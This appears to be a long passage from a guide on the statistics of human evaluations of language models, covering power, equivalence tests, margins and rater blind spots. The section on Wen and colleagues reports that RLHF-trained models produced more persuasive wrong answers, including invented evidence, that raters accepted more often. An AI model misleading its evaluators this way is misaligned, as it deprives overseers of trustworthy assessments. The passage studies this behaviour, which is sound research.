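where *P* is the probability that rater *j* prefers A on prompt *i*. The overall preference for A is *β*, while *u*ᵢ is how far prompt *i* departs from it and *v*ⱼ is how far rater *j* does. The analysis estimates how widely prompts and raters vary and includes both kinds of variation in the uncertainty about *β*. No method can make up for too few prompts, though. Hao and colleagues also ran an analysis that allowed for clustering and for differences between the experts, but used it only as a check, because they had just 15 questions.

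Ignoring the raters can matter as much as ignoring the prompts. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which the same 123 people had rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. From these ratings they simulated one model that matched human responses and another with 30% of its responses altered at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account. In another dataset, groups of people had rated online comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the smallest adequate number of ratings for the same measure from 500 to 2,500.

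### Simulating a study before running it

No short formula gives the required size of a study with ties, repeated outputs and raters who differ from one another, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation in their 2020 study of low power in language research. The researcher assumes a true difference and realistic amounts of variation between prompts and between raters, then has a computer generate artificial results and run the planned significance test on them. After thousands of repetitions, the study's power is the share of tests that are significant and favour the right model. In their simplest example, 65% of people prefer one system. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people about 30% of the time.

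*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used the same method to plan a ranking of 24 transcription systems. It found that about 80 people, each comparing systems in 30 trials, would give a 90% chance of recovering the correct ranking, and the study recruited 106.

Card and colleagues also examined human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers, all of which used rating scales. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. For about a third, the papers didn't report how many ratings each item received.

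The team estimated what such studies could detect, using the variation between items and raters in several large datasets. With the variation found in most of these, three raters and 100 items gave enough power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with less variation, 100 items needed 10 or more ratings each to detect a difference of 0.05. In the three medical studies of blinded experts, only the largest gap, in the hip study, was above 0.2.

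Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about summaries in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They had online workers check whether summaries from 28 systems contained particular facts, then grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE score, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference. Studies at the time typically used 50 to 100 examples, which gave 80% power only when the gap was more than 5 points. For gaps of 1 to 2 points, 100 examples gave about 20% power, and 500 gave about 50%.

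Researchers have since collected larger samples, but they still rarely plan the sample size. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported any statistical measures. Among papers that gave the figures, the median was 170 samples and three raters. If those 170 samples were independent pairs without ties, they would give about 75% power to detect a true preference rate of 60%, but only about 25% for a rate of 55%. Repeated prompts or shared raters would lower the power. Most of the studies, however, used judgements other than pairwise preferences.

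Readers often can't calculate the power themselves either. Mei and colleagues found that 15% of papers gave no sample size and 23% didn't say how many raters took part. According to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the share of cases with a stated total number of raters rose from 49.5% in 2018–2021 to 68.4% in 2022–2025, but the share with a stated number of raters per item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%.

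### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with low power will usually miss a real difference. When it does find one, it will probably overestimate it, because only an unusually lopsided sample can be significant. The tax firm needed at least 15 wins out of 20, a preference rate of 75%, for a significant result. If the true rate were 60%, the significant results in A's favour would average 78%, making A's lead over an even split look almost three times as large as it is.

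When power is low, a significant result can even favour the wrong model. If A's true win rate were 55%, about 6% of studies with 20 prompts would give a significant result, and roughly one in ten of those would favour B. Card and colleagues call this reversal a Type-S error, for sign, and an exaggerated difference a Type-M error, for magnitude.

They also give an example in which two models take a test of 500 questions with right and wrong answers. One model is better by 2 percentage points, and on 90% of the questions the models are both right or both wrong. Those questions behave like ties, which leaves about 50, and the better model wins 60% of them. The power is about 25%, and a significant result will overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. The formula for pairwise comparisons gives a similar result,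 since 194 pairs without ties correspond to 1,940 questions.

Selective publication makes the exaggeration worse. If 100 small teams compared the same two models and only those with significant results published, every published estimate could be too high even if each team analysed its data correctly. Card and colleagues checked the studies in their survey for one sign of this, which is smaller studies reporting larger differences. They found only a slight tendency that was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear how much selective publication distorted those results.

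An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. Suppose the adviser had preferred A on 15 of the 20 prompts. The exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%, but the firm might plan a second, confirmatory study as if the true rate were 75%. The formula would then give a sample size of 29 pairs. If the true rate were 60%, a study of that size would have only about a 12% chance of a significant result in A's favour, and the firm would probably conclude that A's advantage had disappeared.

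## What does "no significant difference" mean in a small study?

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that two models are equally good, because the study may have been too small to detect even a large difference. The tax firm's adviser preferred model A on 12 of 20 prompts, which gave a p-value of 0.50 and a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The adviser's true preference could therefore be anywhere from nearly two in three for B to four in five for A, and a report of "no difference" would leave out that range.

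Medical researchers have also long mistaken nonsignificant results for evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the smallest worthwhile amount, about the same chance as if they were identical. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

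A real effect can go unrecognized for years despite several such studies. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Only five had significant results, but the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. The same could happen with language models. If raters truly preferred A 60% of the time and 24 firms each ran a 20-prompt study, about 21 would find no significant difference.

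A confidence interval helps show whether a non-significant result reflects a small difference or a small study. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) advises researchers to check how closely the values that the data don't rule out cluster around zero. In the table below, raters prefer A on 52% of the non-tied pairs in each of three studies of different sizes.

| Non-tied pairs | p-value | 95% interval for the preference rate |
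|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 42% to 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 49% to 55% |
| 10,000 | <0.001 | 51% to 53% |

The results with 100 and 1,000 pairs are both non-significant, but the one with 100 pairs leaves open a clear preference for either model. With 1,000 pairs, raters have at most a modest preference for A or a very slight preference for B. With 10,000 pairs, there is a real preference for A, but it may be too slight to matter.

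### Two chatbots on heart bypass surgery

A published null result can have a narrow interval and still be hard to interpret. *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling* (Özbakkaloğlu, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's and DeepSeek-R1's answers to 40 questions in Turkish about coronary bypass surgery, such as how soon a patient can drive again. Four heart surgeons scored each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensibility and freedom from unnecessary detail, without knowing which model had written it. DeepSeek averaged 4.32 overall and ChatGPT averaged 4.27 (p = 0.34).

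The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference, but its other figures are enough to reconstruct one. The size of the *t* statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, was 0.967. The standard error was therefore 0.05/0.967, or about 0.052. For 40 questions, the 95% interval extends 2.02 standard errors in each direction:

0.05 ± 2.02 × 0.052

or about −0.06 to 0.16 points, where positive values favour DeepSeek. This reconstruction is approximate because the published averages are rounded. If the unrounded difference were 0.06, the upper end would be about 0.19.

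Even 0.19 is less than 5% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale, so any difference in these surgeons' average scores is probably small. But a small difference in scores doesn't mean the models' answers are equally good.

The overall score combines three criteria, and the models did differ on one of them, accuracy. DeepSeek's median accuracy score was 4.5 and ChatGPT's was 4.25 (p = 0.004), a difference that would still be significant after correcting for testing three criteria. A heart patient may care more about accuracy than about a few unnecessary sentences. When Özbakkaloğlu and colleagues tested each surgeon's accuracy scores separately, three of the four showed no significant difference (p = 0.16, 0.22 and 0.26). A study that used only one of those three surgeons would have missed the difference found by averaging all four.

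The researchers acknowledge that they had not chosen a primary outcome, the one result that would decide the comparison. Readers can therefore cite the overall score as evidence that the models are similar, or the accuracy score as evidence that DeepSeek is better.

The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which can hide a real difference in quality. One surgeon's median accuracy score was 5 for both models. The surgeons disagreed about which answers were better, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.16 for a single surgeon. The interval accounts for random noise in the scores, but not for how closely the scores follow quality.

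Finally, the surgeons scored each model's answers in a separate booklet, and received the second booklet five days after the first. If they were slightly stricter in one session, all 40 of that model's scores would have shifted, which could have hidden a real difference or created a false one. More questions would have narrowed the interval but not removed this problem. Mixing both models' answers in each booklet would have removed most of it.

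Özbakkaloğlu and colleagues describe the differences between the models as limited, but they don't claim that the models are equal. They advise caution, partly because they collected only one answer to each question from each model.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. In an equivalence test, researchers instead start by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a margin they set in advance. This equivalence margin is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They can call the models equivalent only if the data reject that starting assumption. A study that is too small usually won't show equivalence.

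Write *D* for the true difference and Δ for the margin. The null hypothesis is

|*D*| ≥ Δ

which covers two possibilities, that A is better by at least Δ or that B is. The two one-sided tests procedure, often shortened to TOST, tests each possibility separately at the 0.05 level. The models pass only if the data reject both. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, explains how to run the procedure and set the margin.

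A simpler method, which Hoenig and Heisey credit to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann, gives the same answer. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end. The true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at about 5%.

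Suppose the tax firm would treat A and B as interchangeable if the true preference rate were between 45% and 55%. Its 20 prompts could not have shown that the rate was in that range, because even a 10 to 10 split would give a 90% interval of about 30% to 70%.

Passing an equivalence test doesn't mean the difference is zero. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to statistical methods, notes that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero. A difference can also be both significant and within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test, but four of them scored significantly differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points.

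A non-inferiority test checks for a difference in only one direction, such as whether A is better than B by Δ or more. This is enough if B is cheaper and the firm only needs to know that B isn't much worse. The test takes fewer prompts than an equivalence test, but the firm has to choose the direction before seeing the results.

### Choosing the margin

Almost any two models would pass if the margin were wide enough, so the margin should be justified, ideally by the decision the firm has to make. Suppose B saves the tax firm 50p per answer. Whenever B's answer is worse than A's, an adviser spends an extra £10 of time, and whenever B's is better, the adviser saves £10. The firm breaks even if B's losses exceed its wins by 5% of all answers, so its margin should be no more than 5 points of net win rate.

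Another approach is to find the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that patients with lower back pain start to call themselves "slightly better" instead of "equal" when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A study of language models could similarly measure how many points apart two answers can score while an expert is still equally willing to send either.

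Some researchers compare the margin with differences they already consider large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points for eight models near the top of its scale, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. Five points is small compared with that gap, but users might still care about it. The paper also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

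When a study checks an earlier one, its margin can be based on the earlier study's size. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which repeated a brain-stimulation experiment, set its margin at the effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. Suppose a vendor says that experts preferred its model in a study of 50 pairs. That study had a 33% chance of detecting a true preference rate of about 61%. If a larger study shows that the true rate is below 61%, the vendor's study was too small to be good evidence, although experts may still slightly prefer the model.

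Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) had 11 listeners judge how well a small specialised model and GPT-4o mini carried out 30 requests to adjust a loudspeaker's sound. The small model scored 0.115 points higher on a five-point scale, with a p-value of 0.095. The researchers then tested for equivalence with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed, but they would have failed with a margin of 0.2. The researchers justify 0.25 as stricter than a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, which would have been 0.44 points. That rule is based on how much the ratings vary and doesn't measure how much a difference matters to listeners.

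The interval is also probably too narrow. 330 independent trials would give the standard error of 0.069, but the 11 listeners all judged the same 30 pairs of sound settings. If the standard error had been a fifth larger, the models would have failed even at 0.25.

### TextSeal: 6,000 pairs and a 5-point margin

A much larger study shows what stronger evidence of equivalence looks like. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark developed at Meta, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect with a secret key. For each possible next token *v*, the software uses the key and the previous three tokens to calculate a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then picks the token with the highest value of

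*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

where *p*ᵥ is the probability that the model gave the token. Averaged over all possible keys, this picks each token exactly as often as ordinary random sampling would. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *R*, which someone with the key can check. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys so that the same prompt can still produce different outputs.

In theory, the watermark shouldn't make any single answer worse, and Sander and colleagues tested this with human raters. The model GPT-OSS-20B answered 6,000 questions with and without the watermark, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three raters compared each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. The raters had postgraduate education and native-level fluency, but they weren't chosen for expertise in the questions' subjects. They could prefer either answer, call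 both equally good or call both equally bad.

By majority vote, the watermarked version won 643 comparisons, the ordinary version won 620, and the other 4,737 (79%) were ties. The watermarked version's preference rate, which excludes ties, was 50.9% (p = 0.54). Its net win rate, which includes them, was 0.38%, with a 90% interval from −0.6% to 1.4%, well inside the margin of 5 percentage points. Sander and colleagues don't justify that margin, but the overall result would be the same with a margin of 1.5 points.

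The choice of margin mattered more for Arabic, where the watermarked version won 201 comparisons and lost 181. The difference was not significant (p = 0.33), but the equivalence test also failed because the 90% interval ran from about −1.2% to 5.2%, so the Arabic result on its own is inconclusive. Arabic had the same number of prompts as Chinese, Hindi and Japanese but fewer ties, which made its interval wider.

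If the study had used only 60 prompts with the same overall proportions, each version would have won about six comparisons. The result would still have been "no significant difference", but the 90% interval would have extended about 10 percentage points on each side, so the study couldn't have ruled out a net win rate of 9% for either version.

The number of prompts for an equivalence test with 80% power, if the models really are equal, is approximately

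*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *s* / Δ²

where *s* is the share of pairs that aren't ties. The 1.645 comes from testing each side at the 0.05 level. The 1.282 limits the chance of failing each one-sided test to 10%, and so the chance of failing either to 20%. With *s* at 21% and Δ at 5 points, the study needed about 720 prompts. If one version were truly ahead by 2 points, it would need about 1,450, because the true difference would be closer to the margin.

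| Margin in net win rate | Prompts with no ties | Prompts with 40% ties | Prompts with 80% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 857 | 514 | 172 |
| 5 points | 3,426 | 2,056 | 686 |
| 2 points | 21,410 | 12,846 | 4,282 |

With more ties, the test needs fewer comparisons, partly because the same margin becomes more lenient. With no ties, a net win rate of 5% means a preference rate of 52.5%. With 79% ties, as in the watermark study, the same net win rate means raters prefer one version in 62% of the comparisons where they have a preference. A firm that cares about those comparisons should set a narrower margin or use the preference rate.

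Published formulas can also give too small a sample size. The formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would give about 520 prompts for the watermark study. That is enough for 80% power in a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a difference in one direction, but an equivalence test with 520 prompts would have about 60% power.

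The earlier paper *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) recommends equivalence tests partly on the grounds that they typically need smaller samples than tests for a difference. That is true only if the equivalence margin is wider than the difference the other test is designed to detect. With no ties, detecting a net win rate of 10% takes 783 pairs, but showing that the true rate is within 10 points of zero takes 857. The paper planned an equivalence test of models that sort pathology reports for a Canadian cancer registry, in which experts would classify the same reports without seeing the models' decisions. With a 2-point margin and 97.5% power, the plan required 1,506 reports.

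### Equally preferred but not identical

Raters can prefer two models equally even when the models' outputs differ. Sander and colleagues report that their detector found the watermark in 63.3% of cases, at a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary texts. But this figure may not describe the answers that people rated, because the researchers applied the watermark to the model's reasoning (the text it writes before its answer) and don't say whether the detector scored the reasoning or the answer. If only the reasoning carried the watermark, the raters compared answers that followed from watermarked reasoning but weren't watermarked themselves, so their ties are weaker evidence that people wouldn't notice a watermark in an answer.

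Other experiments in the paper tested visible answers from a different model, Qwen 3.5-27B, with reasoning turned off. The detector found a strong signal, with a median p-value below one in a million. Software can therefore detect this watermark in text that people would read, but the study included no human ratings of those answers.

Singh gives a clearer example, using questions with right and wrong answers. Two versions of the same model, compressed by storing its numbers less precisely, answered 1,000 maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on about 18% of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong. Switching versions would therefore barely change a user's overall score, but it would change which problems the model got wrong.

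### Could the raters have noticed a difference?

Careless raters can make two models look equivalent. If they called every pair a tie, the net win rate would be zero and the models would easily count as equivalent. Sander and colleagues treat ties as direct evidence that raters couldn't tell the answers apart, but a rater can notice a difference and still think both answers are equally good. In 706 of the study's ties, all three raters chose different options, so they disagreed rather than judging the answers equal.

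A study can address this with a positive control, a comparison with a known difference that raters should notice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) used one for English-to-Korean translations. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others combined passages from several systems and so were less consistent. Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgements, scoring each passage out of 100. The consistent documents averaged 86.1 and the mixed ones 86.9, a difference within the study's preset margin of 3 points.

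When Kim and colleagues showed three raters pairs of matching extracts and asked which seemed to be the work of a single translator, the raters chose the consistent one in 87.3% of 102 trials. Scoring passages one at a time hadn't captured this difference, so the equivalent scores don't show that the documents were equivalent or that the translators couldn't see the inconsistency.

Another useful check is whether the same procedure can separate models that are known to differ. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested for equivalence within a 5-point margin, using pass-or-fail judgements on 635 rules. GPT-5.3-chat, with added software, passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, but the best GPT-4.1 version would have needed a 12-point margin to pass. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that the judgements were sensitive enough to detect a weaker model. The paper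 takes it as evidence that GPT-5.3-chat's pass wasn't due to low power, but low power makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

The tax firm could use planted mistakes as a positive control, as well as to catch careless raters. The mistakes would need to be about as serious as the smallest difference the firm wants to rule out.

### Power calculated from the result

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate "observed power", the power that the study would have had if the true difference were exactly the one observed. They then treat high observed power as a sign that the null result can be trusted. Hoenig and Heisey show that this adds nothing, because observed power depends only on the p-value. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is approximately

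Φ(*z* − 1.96) + Φ(−*z* − 1.96)

where *z* is the observed difference in standard errors and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x*. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value always gives less.

By this formula, observed power is about 10% for the tax firm's 20 judgements, 16% for the heart bypass study and 9% for TextSeal's 6,000 comparisons. Judged by these figures, the TextSeal result would be the least trustworthy, although it has by far the most data and very strong evidence that the net win rate is close to zero.

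Calculating a study's power after seeing the data can mislead even if researchers use a worthwhile difference instead of the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with a nonsignificant result and a 95% interval from about 0 to 4, in which the test had 97% power to detect a true value of 4. Someone might rule out a value of 4 because the test would probably have detected it, but the interval includes 4. The confidence interval already contains the information that the power calculation is meant to provide.

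These criticisms don't apply to calculating power before a study. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power usually reveals little about a single test, but objects to citing the 2001 paper as proof that researchers should never use observed differences to calculate power.

### What a report of no difference should state

Reports often leave out what readers need to judge a claim of equivalence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or the individual results for the tasks behind the claim. Five came with too little information to check numerically at all.

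A report should give the size of the difference and its confidence interval, not just a p-value. A claim of equivalence also needs the margin, the reason for choosing it, and confirmation that the researchers fixed it before seeing the data. Including the smallest margin at which the models would have counted as equivalent helps readers who need a stricter one. The report should also state the primary outcome and give the result for every criterion, so that a similar overall score doesn't hide a difference in accuracy.

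Readers also need to know how many prompts, outputs per prompt and raters the study used, what share of judgements were ties, and how the analysis handled repeated judgements. The level of agreement between raters and the results of any positive control show whether the raters could have noticed a difference. Releasing the individual judgements lets others check the calculations and combine several small studies.

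The tax firm's report could be short: "One adviser compared single outputs from A and B on 20 prompts and preferred A on 12, with no ties (60%; 95% confidence interval 36% to 81%). The study was too small to show whether the models are equivalent or which is better."

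## Which quality gaps do raters miss even in a large study?

With 2,000 prompts instead of 20, the tax firm could measure its adviser's preference rate to within about two percentage points. That estimate could still be a poor guide to which model is better, because extra judgements average out random mistakes but not mistakes that every rater makes in the same direction.

Suppose model A makes no serious errors, and model B makes one on 20% of prompts but writes more pleasantly. An adviser who notices an error always chooses A's answer. Otherwise the adviser goes by the writing, and chooses A's answer only 45% of the time. If advisers notice a share *c* of B's errors, A's expected preference rate is

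0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 × *c*

which is 56% if they notice every error and 45% if they notice none. They have to notice about 45% of the errors just for A to draw level. If they notice none, a study of 10,000 pairs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 46%, which looks like strong evidence for the worse model.

### Style mistaken for substance

In 2023, many developers were training small open models to copy ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several of these imitation models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They asked 71 lay raters to blindly compare the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The raters considered about 70% of the imitation outputs as good as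 ChatGPT's or better.

Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. The largest of the small models fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT.

The imitation models had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT on a second attempt (83%). GPT-4 judged that 57% of the untrained model's outputs had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong.

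But the ratings and the benchmarks used different prompts, so the raters may have been right about many of the 255 pairs. A model that knows few facts can still write a good birthday message. The study therefore suggests that high ratings on everyday prompts don't show general ability, but it is weaker evidence that raters missed errors in the answers they read.

The raters also weren't experts. They were online workers in English-speaking countries with good approval records. Gudibande and colleagues recommended using domain experts and harder prompts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites an earlier overview in which only 28% of the studies of automatically generated text used experts.

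Experts can judge content separately from style if they have time and clear instructions. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to referee 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The people who posed the problems had solved them but not published the solutions. The referees met in person for two days, and two or three of them read each solution without knowing which of four AI systems had written it. They rejected one solution whose writing they found "generally lucid and readable" because it had only a vague paragraph where the hardest step should have been. They passed another that they considered far too long and badly written because its argument was correct.

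Abouzaid and colleagues helped the referees by telling them to give most weight to correctness and to ask for at most minor revisions to a correct, comprehensible solution, however badly written. A rater told only to "choose the better answer" has no such rule. By the referees' standard, three of the systems passed on five or six problems each, and the fourth, which had technical faults during its run, passed on one.

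### Errors that take longer to find than raters have

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make a model's errors harder to notice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

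The raters judged one output at a time and didn't know which version of the model had produced it. The 35 people on the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten on the programming task, all computing or electronics students, had ten minutes and could run the code.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters accepted more of them. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. After training, raters accepted more of the wrong answers on the reading task than they would have by tossing a coin.

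More raters would not have solved this problem, because if three people each independently accept a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, a majority of them will accept it 72% of the time. Error rates rose for 71% of the raters on the reading task and for nine of the ten on the programming task.

Raters' comments help explain why. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, and some faulty programs passed them all. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

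Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the model's answers during training was never given the passage. Training could therefore make the model more persuasive but had little chance of making it more accurate. In one version of the reading task, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when they supplied the full passages and used a newer model.

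This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models as misleading as Wen and colleagues reported. It matters less to the question of what raters can detect, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and however the model came to write those wrong answers, people accepted most of them on the reading task.

The time limits are a stronger reason for doubt. Raters had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test raters of different ability. An expert with an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, should do better.

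The mathematicians who refereed for Abouzaid and colleagues found errors that a hurried reader would probably miss. One solution was presented as a complete proof but cited a known result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. The organisers wrote that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection. However, nobody had a list of all the errors in the solutions, so the project couldn't measure how many the referees missed.

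Such checking takes a lot of work. The project's first round had no formal referees, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences described some of the solutions as "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in the third round, in October 2026, the organisers made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

Careful reviewers can still miss errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems that people translated into a language a computer can check. They reviewed the translations by hand, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. Reviewers can also miss errors in AI-generated work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints, each with a significant mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Experts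 confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held.

The most direct way to measure how many errors experts miss is to plant some. *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI system that assesses teaching videos, inserted errors into the system's assessments and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If the tax advisers also caught 44% of B's errors, A's expected preference rate would be 49.8%, and even a very large study would probably report no preference.

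Side-by-side comparison may reveal more than this catch rate suggests. A planted error received a lower agreement score than a correct assessment 77% of the time, so the experts often had doubts about errors that they didn't clearly reject. But they were scoring separate assessments, and the figure may not apply to two complete answers that differ in many other ways.

The tax firm can't afford to check all 2,000 pairs fully, but it could pay a second adviser to verify every figure and citation in 100 pairs chosen at random. If the second adviser often found errors in answers that the first had preferred, the firm would know roughly how unreliable the main result was.

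### Failures on one prompt in a hundred

Some failures are obvious to anyone who sees them but happen so rarely that a study may not include any. If a model fails on a share *f* of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a study with 40 prompts, the number used in the heart bypass study, has a 67% chance of containing no failures.

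| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 40 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 67% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |

If raters see no failures in 40 prompts, the same formula shows that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of completing 40 prompts without a failure. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 7.5% for 40 prompts and 1% for 300.

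These figures assume that raters recognise every failure. If they catch only 44%, as in the test with planted errors, a failure rate of 1% looks like 0.44%, and raters need 680 prompts instead of 299 for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

For *SlopBench*, a test of repetitive AI writing, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) collected 1,120 replies from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most were well within the requested length, but three replies that should have been 25 to 70 words ran to more than 2,100. A random sample of 40 replies would have missed all three about 90% of the time.

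A preference rate is a poor measure of rare failures, even in a study large enough to include some. Suppose B fails badly on 1% of prompts. Advisers always choose A on those prompts and choose each model equally often on the rest. A's preference rate is then 50.5%, and a study would need about 78,500 pairs to detect the difference with 80% power. Even if a study detected it, the firm might dismiss such a small preference. But if B saves 50p per answer and 1% of its answers lead to a £1,000 fine, the fines average £10 per answer, 20 times the saving.

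The firm should therefore ask about serious failures separately, for example by having the adviser mark any answer that could lead to a fine. This makes a difference in failure rates much easier to detect. About 770 prompts would give 80% power to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%, if the adviser caught every failure and the two models failed independently.

The firm can also look for failures deliberately, by writing prompts based on past complaints and unusual tax rules, and by using software to search thousands of outputs for easily defined faults, such as a missing attachment. Neither method will find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The firm also can't use the failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts to estimate the rate in its ordinary inbox unless it knows how often such questions come up.

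### Context that raters lack or can't record

Raters can miss errors that depend on context they haven't seen. An adviser who sees only a client's latest email can't tell that model A's reply contradicts a letter the firm sent last month. Similarly, according to Kim and colleagues, early claims that machine translation was as good as human translation came partly from judging sentences separately instead of whole documents.

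Showing raters more text may not be enough to help them detect quality gaps. In one English-to-Korean study, translators scored passages alone, within documents translated by a single system, and within documents that mixed several systems' work. The wider context barely changed the average score, which was 85.6 out of 100 for passages alone and 86.1 within single-system documents. The translators also marked almost the same number of errors per passage, averaging 2.36 for passages alone and 2.31 within single-system documents.

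The translators worked differently when they had context. They spent 61 seconds on each passage in a consistent document, compared with 76 seconds on a passage alone. Scores for passages alone explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for consistent ones, which suggests that a consistent document affected how they judged its parts. But in the mixed documents, they didn't mark more errors near the points where the translation switched from one system to another.

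Raters could usually spot the inconsistency when asked about it directly, so Kim and colleagues blame the scoring method. Raters scored each passage and listed its errors, but they had nowhere to record a problem with the whole document.

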